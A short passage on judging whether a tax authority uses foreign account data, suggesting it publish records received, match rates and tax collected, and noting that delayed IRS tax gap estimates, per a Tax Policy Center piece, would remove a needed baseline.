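The authority should also be able to publish how many foreign account records it received, what share it matched to a taxpayer, and how much tax it collected as a result. If it publishes only the number of records, it may not be using the data. Late or missing estimates of evasion are another bad sign. In the United States, the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* warns that postponing the next estimates would remove the baseline needed to judge the effects of recent tax laws and staff changes.
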